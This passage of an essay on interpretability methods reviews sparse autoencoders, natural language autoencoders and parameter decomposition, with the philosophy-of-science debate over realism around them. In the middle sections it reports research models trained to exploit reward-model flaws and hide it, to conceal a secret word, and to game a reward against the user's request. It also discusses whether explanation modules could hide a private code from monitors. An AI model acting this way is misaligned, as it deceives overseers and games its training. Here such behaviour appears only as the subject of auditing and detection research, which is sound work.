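Researchers usually said that their work relied on linear features and superposition. Smith thought that much of it also assumed monosemanticity, meaning that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand in isolation. If everything a network represents has its own direction, and every direction has such a meaning, then a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. The hope of enumerative safety depends on something like this.

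Smith was unsure how many people would defend the whole hypothesis, but he saw it in their methods. Researchers ranked latents by how easily someone could label them from the texts that activate them. A network might contain something like a counter in a computer program, which tracks how often a step has run. This method would rate the counter as uninterpretable because it matches nothing in the text, even though it has a definite job. Features could therefore be linear and in superposition even if many directions had no label.

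Smith also doubted that the world divides into simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is simpler than "greyhound", or whether a network should have one direction for dogs or one for each breed. He compared an ever larger catalogue of features to a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a man with a perfect memory gives each number its own name and cannot see why the result is not a number system.

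His deeper objection was that explaining recognition by features leads to a regress. If the explanation for how a network recognises Arabic is that it has an Arabic feature, we still need to explain how the network works out when to activate that feature. Citing another feature raises the same question, so the explanation must eventually reach machinery that recognises Arabic without already containing a representation of it.

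Smith took this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that some knowledge is tacit: a system acts on it although no part of the system explicitly represents it. A chess player who consults a mental picture of the board still has to choose a move. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched many possible continuations. It has to store the chosen move in some variable, but it doesn't have to store the reason for the choice.

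Olah inferred from Claude's knowledge of San Francisco coffee shops that an SAE was missing many features. This argument for larger dictionaries assumes that a model needs a dedicated direction for every piece of knowledge, so it would be weaker if some of that knowledge were tacit.

The regress shows that a list of features cannot be a complete explanation, but the features may still be real. An Arabic feature could be a variable that some circuits compute and others read, in which case those circuits end the regress. The chess example establishes only a possibility, and Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions. He concluded that SAEs can show that a model represents something, but cannot guarantee that researchers have found everything that matters.

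A reader asked how anyone could test the strong hypothesis. Smith suggested looking for a structure that has a clear function but is not a single direction, such as the circles that represent days and months. He expected that defenders could save the hypothesis by loosening the definition of "feature". Lakatos would have objected to that change if it gave researchers nothing new to test.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident. He thought the regress had probably always been fatal to versions that include monosemanticity, and asked, "how does the concept feature understand the concept?" He found it easier to defend the claim that directions are a network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but he doubted this too. People still found SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging. Smith welcomed using them as approximations rather than to search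 for the model's true variables, but left open whether they were worthwhile.

### Whether an instrument has a hard core

Without realism, the core commitments survive only in a weaker form. Additive decomposition becomes the claim that a sum of learned directions approximates activation vectors well enough to be informative. Superposition becomes just a reason to try a large dictionary, rather than a claim about what the network stores. The claim that sparsity leads to single meanings changes least, because a latent can have a clear label whether or not the network uses it, as the SAEs trained on random networks showed.

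These weaker claims hardly need the protection that Lakatos thought a hard core receives. For an instrumentalist, an SAE is a technique like principal component analysis, and a collection of techniques doesn't need a hard core. Nobody tries to refute principal component analysis, and people who find it unhelpful for a problem use something else.

Poor results on practical tasks count for more once researchers give up realism. A realist can blame a failed prediction on the usefulness assumption and keep looking for the network's variables. An instrumentalist justifies SAEs only by their usefulness, and would have no reason to train another one if simpler methods beat them at every task. But a loss on one task only counts against using SAEs for similar tasks.

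Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, proposed sorting SAE results by whether the concept was known in advance. SAEs had done badly when someone named the concept beforehand, as in detecting basketball players, making a model more sycophantic or removing its knowledge of biosecurity. They had done well when the task was to discover the concept. For instance, Rajiv Movva and others trained SAEs on news headlines to find out which concepts predict how much attention a headline gets, and the latents included ones for protest, economic inequality and direct requests. Researchers at Anthropic had also used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as a kind of SAE, to find out what a model represents while it adds numbers or plans a rhyme.

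An SAE's latents cannot contain information that is unavailable to a probe on the same activation vector, because the encoder computes them from that vector. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts, which neither a probe nor a prompt does.

This distinction explains results that were already known, which earns a theory little credit by Lakatos's standard. But it also fits other cases, such as the latents that exposed unnoticed dataset flaws in tests by the DeepMind team and by Kantamneni and colleagues. The distinction doesn't settle the question of realism. The headline study would be equally useful if the network that produced the vectors never used the directions the SAE found, because the study's hypotheses are about headlines. A claim about how a model adds numbers, however, needs latents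 that correspond to something the model does. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who co-wrote the paper, later proposed the strongly realist atomic theory, so they apparently saw no conflict between using SAEs as a tool and believing in atoms.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, defended the whole field rather than SAEs in particular. Sceptics had told him that neural networks are too complex to understand. He replied that people designed these systems and can inspect them fully, while biologists are not discouraged from studying systems that nobody designed. He answered the complaint that interpretability has not improved models with examples, including a 2013 method for analysing image classifiers that led its inventors to a better classifier.

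Potts conceded much more about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. Potts wrote that he still had no success story, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and fund interpretability as a long-term investment.

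His defence gives an instrumentalist a reason to be patient with interpretability but not with SAEs in particular, since someone could accept everything he wrote and still switch to another method.

### Replacing the dictionary with English

Anthropic introduced such a method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation vector into a short English text and then turns the text back into a vector. It consists of two modules, each adapted from a copy of the language model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives the vector $x$ in the place where a word would normally enter, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and has to recover the vector:

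$$z \sim V(x), \qquad \hat{x} = R(z), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The loss has the same reconstruction term as an SAE's, but $z$ is now a passage of up to about 500 tokens, and a language model replaces the decoder.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each token. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the vectors after the first stage, and 60–80% after full training.

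Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code the two modules might have developed inside normal-looking sentences.

One case comes close to the success story that Potts was missing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt suggested it, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

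The main quantitative test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and it showed odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it found the common cause of these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

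SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. This counts against Peng and colleagues' distinction, because the agents were looking for an unknown concept, which SAEs should be good at finding. However, the SAE was trained only on general text, and earlier experiments had found that SAEs helped if their training data included the invented documents. SAEs may be good at finding unknown concepts only when the concepts are common enough in their training data.

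The comparison with NLAs is not entirely even because the NLA's modules began as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents. The NLA's own training text also left those documents out, but some of what the verbalizer wrote may still have come from its weights instead of the activation vector. This matters for learning what the vector contains, though it may not matter for an audit. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model.

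### A description that identifies without explaining

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about general themes were more accurate. Deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and check their conclusions by other means.

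Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training criterion. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the vector, not that it is true. Suppose a model had only two activation vectors, one for Korean history and one for French cooking. The verbalizer could write "penguin" for the first and "teapot" for the second, and the reconstructor could learn to recover both perfectly. The initial training on summaries makes this extreme case unlikely, but reconstruction alone would not rule it out.

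There is some evidence of this gap in practice. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev independently built a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same vectors.

Interventions help, but their results can be interpreted in more than one way. In one experiment, the user asked for odd numbers, but the model gave even numbers to get a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which they took as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector might equally represent the task's instructions or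 a tendency towards a certain output, since either would respond to the edit in the same way.

SAEs have a version of the same problem, because their loss doesn't reward readable latents either. But researchers can inspect the simple calculation that produces a latent's activation, and they add the label afterwards, so they can reject the label and keep the latent. They can't do this with an NLA, because it has no latent separate from the label.

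In a more encouraging outside test, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model, and the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. They also gave NLAs vectors made by adding and subtracting activations to form analogies like "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected answer and rarely the subtracted word. This is modest evidence that activations combine by addition, obtained with a method that does not assume they do.

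NLAs drop most of the SAE programme's hard core. They have no dictionary and no penalty on the number of active parts, and they do not need features to be linear or in superposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA might decode information that is stored nonlinearly. NLA research still tries to explain the activation vector and still measures success by reconstruction. The drawback is that an NLA does not show which part of a vector led to a statement, or how the network computed the vector.

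The researchers described SAEs as an existing method limited to weighted sums from a fixed vocabulary, and used SAE latents to check NLA descriptions. They did not present NLAs as another kind of SAE. Two of them, Kantamneni and Marks, had long worked with SAEs. This supports placing the sparse sum of directions in the hard core, since people who knew the programme well treated a method without such a sum as something different.

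### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Other researchers kept the sparse sum but gave up activation vectors. Transcoders are a smaller change. Dunefsky and Chlenski proposed them in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because a typical SAE latent combines many neurons, which makes it hard to trace a computation through an MLP block. A transcoder keeps the sparse dictionary but uses it to imitate the whole block, which changes what the dictionary has to predict.

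Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there, especially since activation-based methods have not produced a single agreed way to divide up a model.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three aims for the parts: they should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The first version needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to work on anything but toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the compute needed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*,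 then applied a further version, VPD, to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part takes the dot product of an activation vector $x$ with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. Adding the remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum of the parts equal the matrix exactly, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

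Sparsity now means that the network should need only a few of its parts for each token. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down. To test the estimates, training multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 is unchanged and a part with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every allowed combination of multipliers. Training tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

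This requirement discourages the kind of splitting that is a problem for SAEs. Suppose a matrix copies vectors of two numbers. One way to split it uses one part to copy the first number and another to copy the second. On the input $(1, 0)$, the second part outputs zero, so it makes no difference whether it is on. Another way is to give every common input its own part. The part for $(0.6, 0.8)$ reads and writes along that direction, so it returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ by itself. This split looks sparser because each input needs only one part. But it fails the requirement, because if that part is on when the input is $(1, 0)$, it adds $(0.36, 0.48)$ and the output becomes $(1.36, 0.48)$.

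When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used more latents whenever they had more available. The main decomposition had 9,972 parts in use, by a slightly different count, and the model needed about 205 of them per token.

Two of the parts are relevant to whether features are sparse, because they matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction destroyed this behaviour in every attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) that had shown it clearly. The network therefore uses at least some parts almost constantly, though most of the other parts in that layer are active on only a fraction of tokens.

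VPD also has faults. Running the model with only the parts that had non-zero importance on each token raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. This compares well with the 10% that OpenAI's researchers reported for their GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents, which replaced only one layer, though the models are too different for a strict comparison. A short search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changed the predictions moderately, but a longer one ruined them. Some of that damage may be acceptable, because a long search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would otherwise rarely matter.

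The first practical test also resembled the experience with SAEs. The researchers edited one part by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun had co-written the interim report that both founding papers of 2023 drew on. Bart Bussmann had helped to show that SAEs do not find a unique set of units, and then to develop Matryoshka SAEs. All three co-wrote the VPD paper, which treats SAEs and transcoders as rival, activation-based methods. They kept sparsity, addition and room for superposition, yet described the result as a different approach. This judgement, from people who had worked on SAEs themselves, supports adding activation vectors to the hard core.

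They also kept much of the realism that Smith had given up. Braun and colleagues hoped to provide a conceptual foundation for "features", and the VPD paper calls parts that meet all its conditions strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, though a footnote adds that this requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist in real networks. Researchers can therefore use SAEs without being realists, and can remain realists after they stop using SAEs.

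The table sets these methods beside the commitments, along with the use of MLP neurons as ready-made units.

| Method | What it describes | A sum of directions or parts? | Few active at a time? | Room for superposition? | Realism about the parts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, realist reading | Activation vectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAE, instrumental reading | Activation vectors | As an approximation | Yes | Optional | No |
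| Transcoder | How an MLP block turns its input into its output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the researcher |
| MLP neurons | MLP activations and outputs | Yes, with nothing to learn | A finding, not a requirement | Not needed among neurons | Yes, they are physical parts of the network |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activation vectors | No | No | Not needed | Depends on the researcher |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights | Yes, a sum of simple matrices | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with some stated doubt |
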